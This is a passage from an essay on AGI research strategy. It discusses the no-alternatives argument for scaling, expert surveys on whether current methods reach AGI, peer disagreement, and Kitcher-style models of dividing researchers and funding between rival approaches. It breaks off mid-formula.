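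### The no-alternatives argument

Some scientists draw the opposite lesson and trust a theory more when it has no known rival. String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, had dominated fundamental physics for about 30 years when Johansson and Matsubara (2009) noted in *String Theory and General Methodology* that it had still produced no new testable predictions. Many of its supporters trusted it partly because it seemed to have no alternatives. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) tried to show in *The No Alternatives Argument* that this can be a legitimate reason.

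They consider scientists who have looked hard for an alternative to a theory and found none. A theory is right, in their sense, if it agrees with all past and future observations. They need five premises:

- If someone already knew how many adequate alternatives exist, the failed search would tell them nothing more about whether the theory is right.
- The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem, which includes the skill and resources of the people searching.
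- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory is right.
- The number of alternatives is uncertain, and for at least two of the possible numbers, the smaller one makes both a failed search and the theory's success more likely.

The failed search therefore raises the probability that the theory is right. It suggests that there are few alternatives, and if there are few, scientists are less likely to have picked the wrong one. The proof even allows for infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are that many. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) shows that the proof also works without the second premise.

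The premises are fairly mild, so most critics dispute the size of the effect or the claim that no alternative exists. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof guarantees only an increase that may be negligible. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities needed for a significant increase are plausible in a successful field. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, thinks the proof could persuade only people who already accept that something other than observation can support a theory.

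Rovelli's simpler objection is that any theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions, and that supporters of loop quantum gravity, string theory's main competitor, also call their theory the only game in town. Oriti (2017) adds in *No alternative to proliferation* that a theory usually ends up without alternatives because scientists have defined the problem to suit it or dismissed other ideas as too undeveloped. Their reasons for those decisions are then the evidence, and the lack of alternatives adds no further evidence.

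### "Nothing else works as well as scaling"

Supporters of scaling can make a similar argument. No other approach has produced a system as broad as the leading language models, although people have worked on some of the others for decades.

The fifth premise fails for the claim that scaling will reach AGI. In physics, more alternatives mean more ways for the chosen theory to be wrong, but several other workable routes to AGI would not make scaling any less likely to reach it, and might even suggest that AGI is easier than people thought. The premises fit better if the claim is that scaling is the best route, the one that would take the least money and time if every approach had a fair trial, because only one approach can be the best.

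The argument supports that claim more strongly the harder people have tried the rivals. Suppose there is an even chance that no serious rival exists and an even chance that several do. Scaling has an 80% chance of being the best route if there are none, since the best route might be one that nobody could recognise today, and a 20% chance if there are several. Its overall chance before anyone searches for rivals is therefore 50%. A search is certain to fail if there are no serious rivals. If there are several, a thorough search fails 20% of the time and a cursory one fails 95% of the time.

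| Kind of search | Probability that scaling is best, after the search fails |
|---|---|
| Thorough | 70% |
| Unknown, with each kind equally likely at first | 58% |
| Cursory | 51% |

In the middle case, the failure also raises the probability that the search was cursory from 50% to 62%, which is a bigger rise than scaling gets. Dawid and colleagues concede that, in general, a failed search may do more to show that a problem is too hard for present science than to show that the theory is right.

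The search has been closer to cursory for several of the rivals, because money and hardware limit how seriously anyone can try an approach. The world-model system LeWAM, for instance, was tiny compared with a large language model. Symbolic AI, by contrast, had most of the field's support for years, so its failure to produce general intelligence is stronger evidence against it. The companies that now scale language models would also profit enormously from a cheaper method, and they employ many people who could find one. Because the search has been uneven, the argument that nothing else works as well is stronger against old, well-funded approaches than against new ones.

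Oriti also warns that the argument can strengthen the consensus it starts from, for example if investors fund only scaling because it lacks a rival. Oriti mentions a fairer measure, which is an approach's rate of progress relative to the people, time and money it has received. This would favour small programmes that are improving quickly, although early progress is often the easiest.

Dawid suggests two other arguments that could support the case. One is that a theory unexpectedly explains things it was not designed to explain. Language models do well on this count, since developers trained them to predict text and they turned out to be able to translate, write programs and answer questions about law. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) reports that Dawid finds the three arguments compelling when at least two of them apply. Oriti would ask whether the models'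 success comes from text prediction or from a more general principle that a rival could adopt, such as using vast amounts of computation, and the way to find out is to build that rival.

The remaining argument is based on how often theories without alternatives have succeeded. For decades before experiments found the Higgs particle in 2012, particle physicists saw no alternative to the Higgs mechanism, their explanation of how particles get mass. In AI, by contrast, a researcher in the mid-1970s could have said that nothing else worked as well as symbolic AI, but neural networks later overtook it. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and physics may be a poor guide to AI anyway.

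### Where the two researchers disagree

The optimist and the sceptic can at least use the calculation to find where they disagree. If both accept a likelihood ratio of 2, they disagree about the starting odds, and they can examine their reasons for choosing 80% and 20%, such as how they read the history of neural networks. If the sceptic's ratio is 1, they disagree about what people would observe if an ingredient were missing, and more results of the same kind would not change the sceptic's mind.

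Bayes' rule doesn't supply the starting odds or the likelihoods. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, argues that Bayesian accounts are better at reconstructing scientific problems than at solving them. That is largely true of the dispute over AGI, where researchers take the probabilities from the same intuitions they wanted to check rather than from measurements.

Using ranges is more honest. A sceptic who is unsure whether the starting probability is 10% or 40%, and whether the likelihood ratio is 1.5 or 3, ends up somewhere between 14% and 67% after one result. That wide range fairly reflects how little the result has settled. Narrowing the starting probability would help more than narrowing the ratio. Fixing the starting probability at 20% leaves a range of 27% to 43%, while fixing the ratio at 2 leaves a range of 18% to 57%.

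## What expert majorities and expert disagreement show

Outsiders who don't know what starting odds to use can borrow them from experts. The most often quoted survey comes from a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It collected answers from 475 people for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of these respondents, 67% worked or studied mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. On the question about AGI, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

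### What the 76% meant

"Current approaches" could mean only training ever larger networks to predict text. It could also include reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 had made prominent six months earlier, or even every kind of neural network. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* treats the 76% as a judgment about large language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* does the same in its headline, although the article refers to existing AI systems in general. The term "AGI" was vague too. Francesca Rossi, who led the project, says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things" by it.

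Because of this ambiguity, later events have not shown whether the majority was right. Since March 2025, language models have largely mastered the ARC puzzles and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Respondents who had only text prediction in mind can answer that much of this progress came from reinforcement learning. That answer is weaker for respondents who meant all neural networks, but they can point out that the models still don't learn on the job.

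Other results from the survey are weaker than they sound. The Decoder reports that over 60% of researchers think human-like reasoning must be at least 50% symbolic. AAAI gives the figure as 61.8%, but only about 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so about 160 people, or a third of all respondents, said they held this view. It is also unclear how to measure whether a language model that writes and runs programs is half symbolic.

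People also tend to answer questions about their own subject. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 79% said that reasoning was relevant to their research. Only 31% of respondents took the questions on embodied AI, which concerns machines that act in the physical world, and three quarters of them thought embodiment was important for the future of AI. AAAI warns about this bias, which may also have affected who answered the AGI questions.

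Some respondents may also have been judging older systems. Henry Kautz, who chaired one of the report's chapters, says in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that perceptions of AI lag a year or two behind the technology, even among AI researchers. In early 2025, respondents with that lag would have been judging models that answered without reasoning at length.

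### Surveys published in 2026

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2025 survey is Cybernews's October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Scepticism about current methods may have weakened since 2025, but Cybernews asked different people a different question. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the true figure for the first answer could be from about 43% to 62%.

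Most of the same researchers thought AGI already existed or would within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% said such a system already existed, and another 43.7% expected one within five years. Those two groups total 68 people, and 54 respondents said a breakthrough was needed, so at least 19 must have given both answers. A researcher can therefore doubt that current methods are enough and still expect AGI soon.

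Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers a great deal. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave an even chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. About 10% of those invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

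Another 2026 survey used a stricter definition of AGI than Cybernews did and got a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of experts and unusually accurate forecasters, counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050.

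*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that in 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. AI solved one in 2026, which settled that disagreement. The result favours the optimists' view by a likelihood ratio of 81/30, or 2.7, which is useful but far from decisive. The review adds that nobody can have a record of predicting AGI itself.

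### When a majority is evidence

The usual argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that 101 people judge a question with two possible answers, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

Σ C(101, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The sum is about 98%. On average about 61 are right, and chance rarely moves the number below 51. But if all 101 copy one judge, the majority is right only as often as that judge, 60% of the time.

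Researchers who have read the same papers and used the same benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose their shared evidence misleads them a quarter of the time, and each researcher is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 75% of the time, and asking thousands more people who share that evidence would hardly help.

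| Judges | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 101 independent judges, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| 101 judges whose shared evidence misleads them a quarter of the time | 75% |
| 100 judges in five equal groups, with everyone in a group copying one member | 68% |
| 101 judges who all copy one of their number | 60% |
| 101 independent judges, each right 45% of the time | 16% |

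The last row matters because nobody knows whether AI researchers would do better than chance on this question. They did not when Wen and colleagues asked them to predict the results of much smaller experiments. If most of them share a bias, a larger majority could even be less reliable than a smaller one.

By the same reasoning, the 76% figure means little by itself. If 100 independent judges with 60% accuracy split 76 to 24, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5^52, or more than a billion to one, which is far more certainty than a questionnaire can justify. If those 100 people represent only five independent judgements that split four to one, the ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4. That would move someone from 50% to 77%, which seems more reasonable.

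### Employers, careers and self-selection

It is doubtful that researchers' opinions are independent, partly because researchers share interests as well as evidence. Fortune (2025) notes that company leaders' predictions of early AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. If a chief executive would announce that AGI was near 90% of the time when it was and 75% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

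Academics have a personal stake in whether scaling is enough. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, so if it is, most academics will have little part in the most important work in their field. A professor who has spent 20 years on another method would also have to accept that much of the effort was unnecessary. This doesn't make the professor wrong, and people who have spent their careers on a method usually know its problems and possibilities better than anyone else.

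A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, though people can have several interests. In early 2025 LeCun told a news agency that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. He was still at Meta, which was investing heavily in those models, so the statement was awkward for his employer, but it was also helpful to his own research programme.

Self-selection can produce large majorities without any new evidence. Suppose 1,000 students are choosing where to work, and 300 of them have a hunch that scaling will succeed. If 80% of those 300 and 10% of the other 700 join companies that scale language models, the companies end up with 310 people, 77% of whom believe in scaling. Of the 690 who go elsewhere, 91% doubt it. Surveys of the two groups would find strong expert majorities on opposite sides, but both would reflect only the students' original hunches.

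Other approaches also attract people who already favour them. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* says that people who attended a 2009 conference on AGI were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about when human-level AI would arrive. A survey of people who build cognitive architectures would presumably find that most of them favour that approach.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have studied a simpler case, disagreement between "epistemic peers", who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic who each calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own.

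Adam Elga defended a similar position that year in *Reflection and Disagreement*, which philosophers call the equal weight view. Before doing the sum, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to have made the mistake. The disagreement alone gives them no reason to change that opinion.

Thomas Kelly replies in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that people should go by the total evidence, which here means both the bill and the fact that two competent people disagree about it. If the bill comes to $43 each, the friend who got $43 reasoned better and need not move all the way to the middle. If splitting the difference were always enough, two people who had both badly misread their evidence could become reasonable just by doing so. But the friend who got $45 will feel equally entitled to stand firm.

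If an optimist gives current methods an 80% chance of reaching AGI and a sceptic gives them 20%, both should move to about 50% under the equal weight view. Under Kelly's view, whoever has judged the evidence better can stay closer to their original figure, but nobody's track record shows who that is.

The lack of a record does not prove that Amodei and LeCun are equally good judges. Elga also points out that opponents in a dispute like the one over abortion disagree about so many related questions that they may not regard each other as peers. Amodei and LeCun could say the same, since they disagree about what benchmarks show and what a language model understands. But those questions are also unsettled, and if each side could treat them as proof of the other's poor judgement, everyone could ignore everyone else. An outsider doesn't have even this reason to discount either man's view, so giving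 the two views equal weight seems the best default.

Kelly's view is more useful when an outsider can check part of an argument. For example, anyone can see that LeCun's formula for compounding errors assumes that models never recover from a mistake, and give less weight to opinions that depend on it. When outsiders can't follow the arguments, the experts' opinions are almost all the evidence they have, and the two views lead to much the same conclusion.

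Experts often have different evidence. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describing a conversation with someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. The person claimed to have inside information but could not say what it was. Such insiders may know more than any professor, but outsiders cannot tell whether the hidden evidence is strong or an enthusiastic employee has misread it.

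Averaging experts' probabilities can also be a mistake when the experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each moves to 80% because of a separate, independent experiment. Each experiment multiplied the odds by four, so together they multiply the odds by 16, and someone who trusts both should be at 94%. This is why it helps to ask experts for their reasons as well as their probabilities.

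### What changed Patel's mind

People who change their minds can be more informative than people who repeat a familiar position, because they had to overcome some commitment to their old view. Patel had argued for a year and a half that language models lacked basic learning abilities, and as recently as early 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

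Progress in mathematics strongly influenced Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is also full of problems with measurable answers, such as whether a change lowers a model's loss. He cites evidence that models have begun to do this research, including Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

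Patel still thinks the models lack some abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that a GPT-6 model can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now thinks automated AI researchers will find the missing abilities, making progress like that from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in a single year. He could therefore have agreed with AAAI's 76% and still expect AGI within a few years, as at least some of the Cybernews respondents did.

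Patel's argument depends on AI research being as easy to check as mathematics. Cindy Wu objected that deciding what to measure is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. That is a reasonable test of learning, but some experiments on it could take a lot of time or computation, so having a measure does not guarantee rapid progress.

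In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson interprets much of the same evidence differently. He suspects that intelligence is mostly a large collection of particular skills, so an AI that became superhuman at mathematics and programming might not be much better at other jobs. He points out that spending on programmers' wages has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI made programmers much more productive. Patel has a partial answer, which is that researchers invented the network design behind language models for translation, and it later proved useful for many other things. They disagree, then, about how far improvements found in work that can be checked will spread to other work.

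Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind also expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself fast enough to make about ten years of progress in six months on a fixed supply of computers. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement above 50%. Both expect AI to contribute to research, but they disagree about whether each improvement will make the next one easy enough to keep the process going without more hardware.

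Erdil gives the longer forecast even though he works for a company that would benefit from excitement about early AGI. Kokotajlo gives the shorter one and works outside the companies. Neither view is the one his job would lead us to expect, which makes each man a little more credible, though neither has a track record on this question.

Several other people shortened their forecasts at about the same time. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027. Many were reacting to the same METR report on Anthropic's faster progress, so treating each forecast as separate evidence would count that report several times.

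thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks much of this was people catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. That criticism has some force, because anyone who expects a future report to persuade them should already have moved part of the way. Still, METR staff spent three months inside Anthropic and saw data that outsiders could not, so their report gave people a better reason to believe what the company had been saying.

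### Advice for an outsider

Someone with no opinion on whether current methods will reach AGI could start from the Cybernews answers. If "enough" stands for a 90% chance, "might be" for 50% and "a breakthrough is needed" for 10%, the average is about 37%. The sample was small and these percentages are guesses, so anything from 20% to 60% would be a reasonable starting point. An estimate of 2% or 98% would be hard to defend using expert opinion alone.

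The reasons experts give deserve more attention than the number of additional experts who agree. Ten researchers who cite the same report should persuade an outsider little more than the report itself would. A forecaster who explains what changed their mind gives others something to check, and one who predicts a particular event within nine months will soon have a small track record. The date of an opinion also matters, since an expert who was well informed in early 2025 may have been thinking of very different systems from today's.

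Outsiders can also ask experts narrower questions about the methods they use every day. Someone who trains language models can say which problems remain after several attempts to fix them, and someone who builds world models can say how far ahead their systems plan reliably. These answers are especially useful when experts admit a weakness in their own approach.

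## Working on an approach without believing it will succeed

Experts can have good reasons to work on an approach even when they see its weaknesses and expect it to fail. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan explained why by distinguishing between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it "as if it were true" (Laudan, quoted in Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*), while pursuing it means spending time developing and testing it. An engineer designing a bridge has to accept some theory of how steel behaves, but a student can choose a research topic without accepting anything about how the research will turn out.

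Scientists have often pursued theories they did not accept. For most of the nineteenth century, many chemists used and developed John Dalton's theory of atoms but were reluctant or unwilling to accept it, according to Whitt's *Theory Pursuit*. One of them, Edward Frankland, did not want anyone to think he was a blind believer in it.

### What a 10% chance can justify

*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) compares pursuing an idea to making an investment. The expected gain depends on how valuable the possible findings are and how likely the work is to produce them. An idea is worth pursuing if this gain justifies the resources required, or if it offers a better return than the alternatives. Weak evidence, such as an analogy with the brain, can therefore justify trying an idea without justifying belief in it.

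Investors could reasonably fund LeCun's company, AMI Labs, even if they thought it would probably fail. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a value of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The investors therefore own about 23% of a company worth $4.53 billion. If they think it has a 10% chance of being worth $45 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, they would get their money back on average, ignoring the long wait and any shares the company sells later. If success would instead make it worth $60 billion, they would expect a profit. The company could also become that valuable by making good robots, without coming near AGI, so the investment is very weak evidence that the investors believe world models will lead to AGI.

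The same 10% chance would not justify telling the public that world models will reach AGI. Anyone who holds that estimate should say that world models will probably fail. LeCun is far more confident, but people can fund or join his company without sharing his confidence.

Lichtenstein points out in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* (2021) that it is often unclear what scientists mean by "choosing" a theory. Part of the dispute over AGI comes from this ambiguity. Someone who expects scaling to succeed can still want another group to build world models, and the 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted current approaches were not saying that companies should stop developing them. The two sides still disagree about which approach will work and how to divide money and people between the approaches.

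Some projects are worth pursuing because any result would be useful. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, from which physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Few AGI projects are likely to be as informative either way, because the failure of a small system is weak evidence of whether a larger one would work.

### Whether good researchers need to be overconfident

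It is hard to spend ten years on something with a 10% chance of success. People who judged the odds correctly might give up at the first setback, or never start, and Sutskever's top-down belief is partly a way of avoiding this. Stubbornness has sometimes helped science. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, above all Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, as Kitcher (1990) notes in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, and they were right. The chemist Joseph Priestley was just as persistent in wrongly defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release. Kitcher thinks it was still good for chemistry that a few people gave the old theory every chance.

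But nineteenth-century chemists did useful work on atoms for decades without being sure that atoms existed. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum seems to have a similar attitude. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) quotes an interview in which he hopes that his group's work will eventually succeed as backpropagation did, "but it might take another couple decades".

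Overconfidence is harmful too, because it makes researchers slow to notice that an idea has failed and misleads the students and funders who rely on their judgement. According to the Associated Press's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Louis Castricato had been studying language models for more than seven years when he began to feel that he was reaching a dead end. He may have been wrong, but a researcher who is certain of success will rarely ask whether their approach is a dead end.

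Overconfidence seems to help mainly when nothing else keeps people working on a neglected idea, in which case a field may depend on a few overconfident people. A secure job or a long grant could also keep people working on the idea, without requiring them to misjudge the odds.

### How to divide researchers between two approaches

Kitcher considers what is best for a whole field. He imagines that at noon on April 23, 1787, an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier lowers the probability of the phlogiston theory from 51% to 49%. If every chemist works on the most probable theory, they all switch to Lavoisier's as soon as they hear the news. Each has acted reasonably, but someone in charge of all the chemists would have wanted some to work on each theory, both before and after noon.

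Kitcher used mathematical models to study this problem, and a simple version shows how they work. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom n work on approach A and m on approach B. The chances of success are

P(A) = 0.7n/(n + 10)

P(B) = 0.3m/(m + 10)

Approach A has at most a 70% chance of success, and B has at most 30%. Ten researchers give either approach half its maximum chance, and each additional person helps less than the one before. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(B)).

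| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 64% | 0% | 64% |
| 90 | 10 | 63% | 15% | 69% |
| 80 | 20 | 62% | 20% | 70% |
| 74 | 26 | 62% | 22% | 70% |
| 50 | 50 | 58% | 25% | 69% |

The best split is 72 to 28, but any of the last four rows is nearly as good. The only serious mistake in the table is leaving nobody on B. When everyone is on A, the hundredth researcher adds 0.06 percentage points to the field's chance of success. That person would raise it by 0.9 points by moving to B. So a researcher who thinks A is far more likely to succeed can still contribute more by working on B.

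Researchers don't have to be selfless for this to happen. Suppose that if an approach succeeds, each person who worked on it has an equal chance of winning a prize. With everyone on A, each has a 0.64% chance, but the first person to switch to B would have a 2.7% chance. People keep switching until 74 are on A and 26 are on B, when everyone has a 0.83% chance. That is almost exactly the best split for the field. Kitcher concludes that a desire for fame can sometimes divide scientists better than a pure concern for truth.

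Science credits a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if someone else was very close. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this custom as a way to distribute effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. If only the first approach to succeed in the example wins a prize, and each is equally likely to be first when both work, the balance shifts to about 80 on A and 20 on B. The field still has a 70% chance of success.

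These results depend on researchers knowing the odds. If everyone wrongly thought that B's limit was 10% instead of 30%, only five people would choose it, and the field's true chance of success would fall to 67%. If they put the limit below 7%, nobody would choose it. A few people overconfident about B would then improve the field's chance of success. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have criticised Kitcher's and Strevens's models on similar grounds. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the models behave very differently, so the models don't show that the priority rule ensures the best division.

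The benefit of dividing a field also depends on how the approaches' chances of success are related. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that two methods could not both work. In that case the best split in the example is about 62 to 38, which raises the chance of success from 64% to 84%. If B could work only where A also worked, moving people to B would be useless. The approaches to AGI are probably somewhere in between. World models and language models both rely on large neural networks, so some obstacles would stop both but might not stop program search. A fund that wants protection against the failure of scaling should therefore prefer approaches that would fail for different reasons.

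### When news travels too fast

A field can start with a good division of labour and lose it as results come in. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers who can study either a well-understood treatment or a new one that might be better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each studies the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it.

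When all four hear both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again or discovers the mistake. The chance of this bad luck is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would still have been about 56%, and she would have run another test.

Zollman then ran computer simulations of groups arranged in different ways. Groups in which each member heard only from two neighbours reached the right conclusion more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took much longer. In a poorly connected group, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, and the others can later correct them.

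Later work showed that the benefit of limited communication is fairly rare. In Zollman's simulations, the two options were hard to tell apart because one succeeded 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested larger differences, groups of up to 100 and much more data per round. Limited communication helped only when the group was small, the data scarce and the options nearly equal. Otherwise it only slowed learning. Zollman (2025) reviews the wider field in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and says there is no simple answer to whether more connections are good or bad.

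The choice between approaches to AGI has some features of the hard case, since few groups can run large experiments and the results are ambiguous. However, the trap in Zollman's example also requires that work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one. In AI, work on one approach often helps another. For example, better chips and training methods for language models also make world models cheaper to train. A discouraging early result is therefore less likely to end an approach for good.

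Keeping researchers ignorant is also a wasteful way to protect variety. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many arrangements help groups solve problems by keeping different solutions alive for a while before the group agrees. These include poor communication and people's reluctance to change their habits. A funder could get the same benefit by paying a few groups to continue after a bad result and publishing everything they find.

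Companies often have commercial reasons to keep their results private. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) takes its title from a TechCrunch headline that September. Secrecy might stop one company's failure from discouraging the rest, but it may also lead several companies to waste money on the same mistake.

### Hardware and the narrowing of AI research

In the example with 100 researchers, A and B respond equally well to effort, but real approaches don't start out equal. Sara Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea succeeds partly because suitable hardware happens to exist. Deep learning is an example. Its main ideas, as Klinger and colleagues recount, were decades old before suitable graphics chips let researchers use them on a large scale.

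Suppose that B lacks suitable chips and software, and so needs 100 researchers instead of ten to get halfway to its limit. Nobody would then leave A for the sake of a prize. Even the best division, about 80 to 20, would raise the field's chance of success by only half a percentage point. Neglecting B would be sensible, even though its ultimate prospects are unchanged. To change this, a funder would have to pay for the missing tools as well as researchers, but no single group has much reason to do so if its rivals can use the tools too.

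Klinger and colleagues examined whether AI research was becoming narrower. They used a program to sort papers by topic in a collection of 1.84 million scientific articles that ended in August 2020, then applied three measures of variety to the AI papers. Variety had stopped increasing in the years before 2020, even though 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018. Research involving private companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation. Topics connected with symbolic methods had become a smaller share of AI research.

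These measurements are out of date, since they end before ChatGPT and the investment that followed it. They also measure shares, whereas in Kitcher's models an approach's chance of success depends on how many people work on it. If a field grows tenfold while one approach's share halves, that approach still has five times as many researchers. The growing cost of experiments is probably a bigger threat to the smaller approaches than their falling share of papers.

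### Large bets on other approaches

The European Union made one of the largest public investments in an alternative approach when it launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with plans to spend about €1 billion over ten years. Markram, its leading advocate, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management, and threatened a boycott. After a critical review the following year, the project changed its leadership and broadened its aims. It ended in 2023 after costing about €600 million. It produced detailed brain maps and shared computing tools, but not a simulated human brain.

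The project might have been defensible as a long shot with useful by-products, but Markram promised a result by a certain date, as if the main scientific questions were already settled. This invited people to judge the project by that promise. The dispute also shows a weakness in leaving the division of labour to a central funder. Unlike Kitcher's ruler, who can see how good each theory is, a real committee may have to rely on the applicant's confidence.

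Private investors have since become the main backers of alternatives. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in 2026, which BusinessCloud calls a European record for a first funding round. According to Financial Express, World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded to develop world models, had recently raised $1 billion. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports that Amazon joined the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD in a €267 million round for Odyssey. According to Fortune (2026), some of Silver's former colleagues have founded Reflection AI, which says it is also pursuing superintelligence.

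The companies with known figures, including AMI Labs and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, have raised over $6 billion. That is a lot by the standards of academic research, as AMI Labs alone raised more in one round than the Human Brain Project spent in ten years. But the total is only a few percent of the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on AI hardware and energy, and some of it may not support a true alternative, since Safe Superintelligence has said little about its methods. The largest companies also explore other approaches themselves. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world".

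The number of investors is also a poor guide to how promising an approach is. Zollman describes an experiment in which people take turns to draw three marbles from a bag and announce whether they think it contains more red or more blue. Suppose the first person says red. The second draws two blue and one red, but should also say red, because the first must have drawn at least two red. The third person therefore learns very little from the second announcement. A long line of reasonable people can all give the wrong answer in this way, and investors who see their rivals' decisions but not their reasons are in a similar position. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

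### The case for concentration

Small efforts can be a waste of money if an approach needs a certain number of people, or a certain amount of computation, before it can show anything. Kitcher modelled this with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If 100 researchers are enough for an approach to reach its limit, then n researchers bring it to a fraction

3(n/100)² − 2(n/100)³

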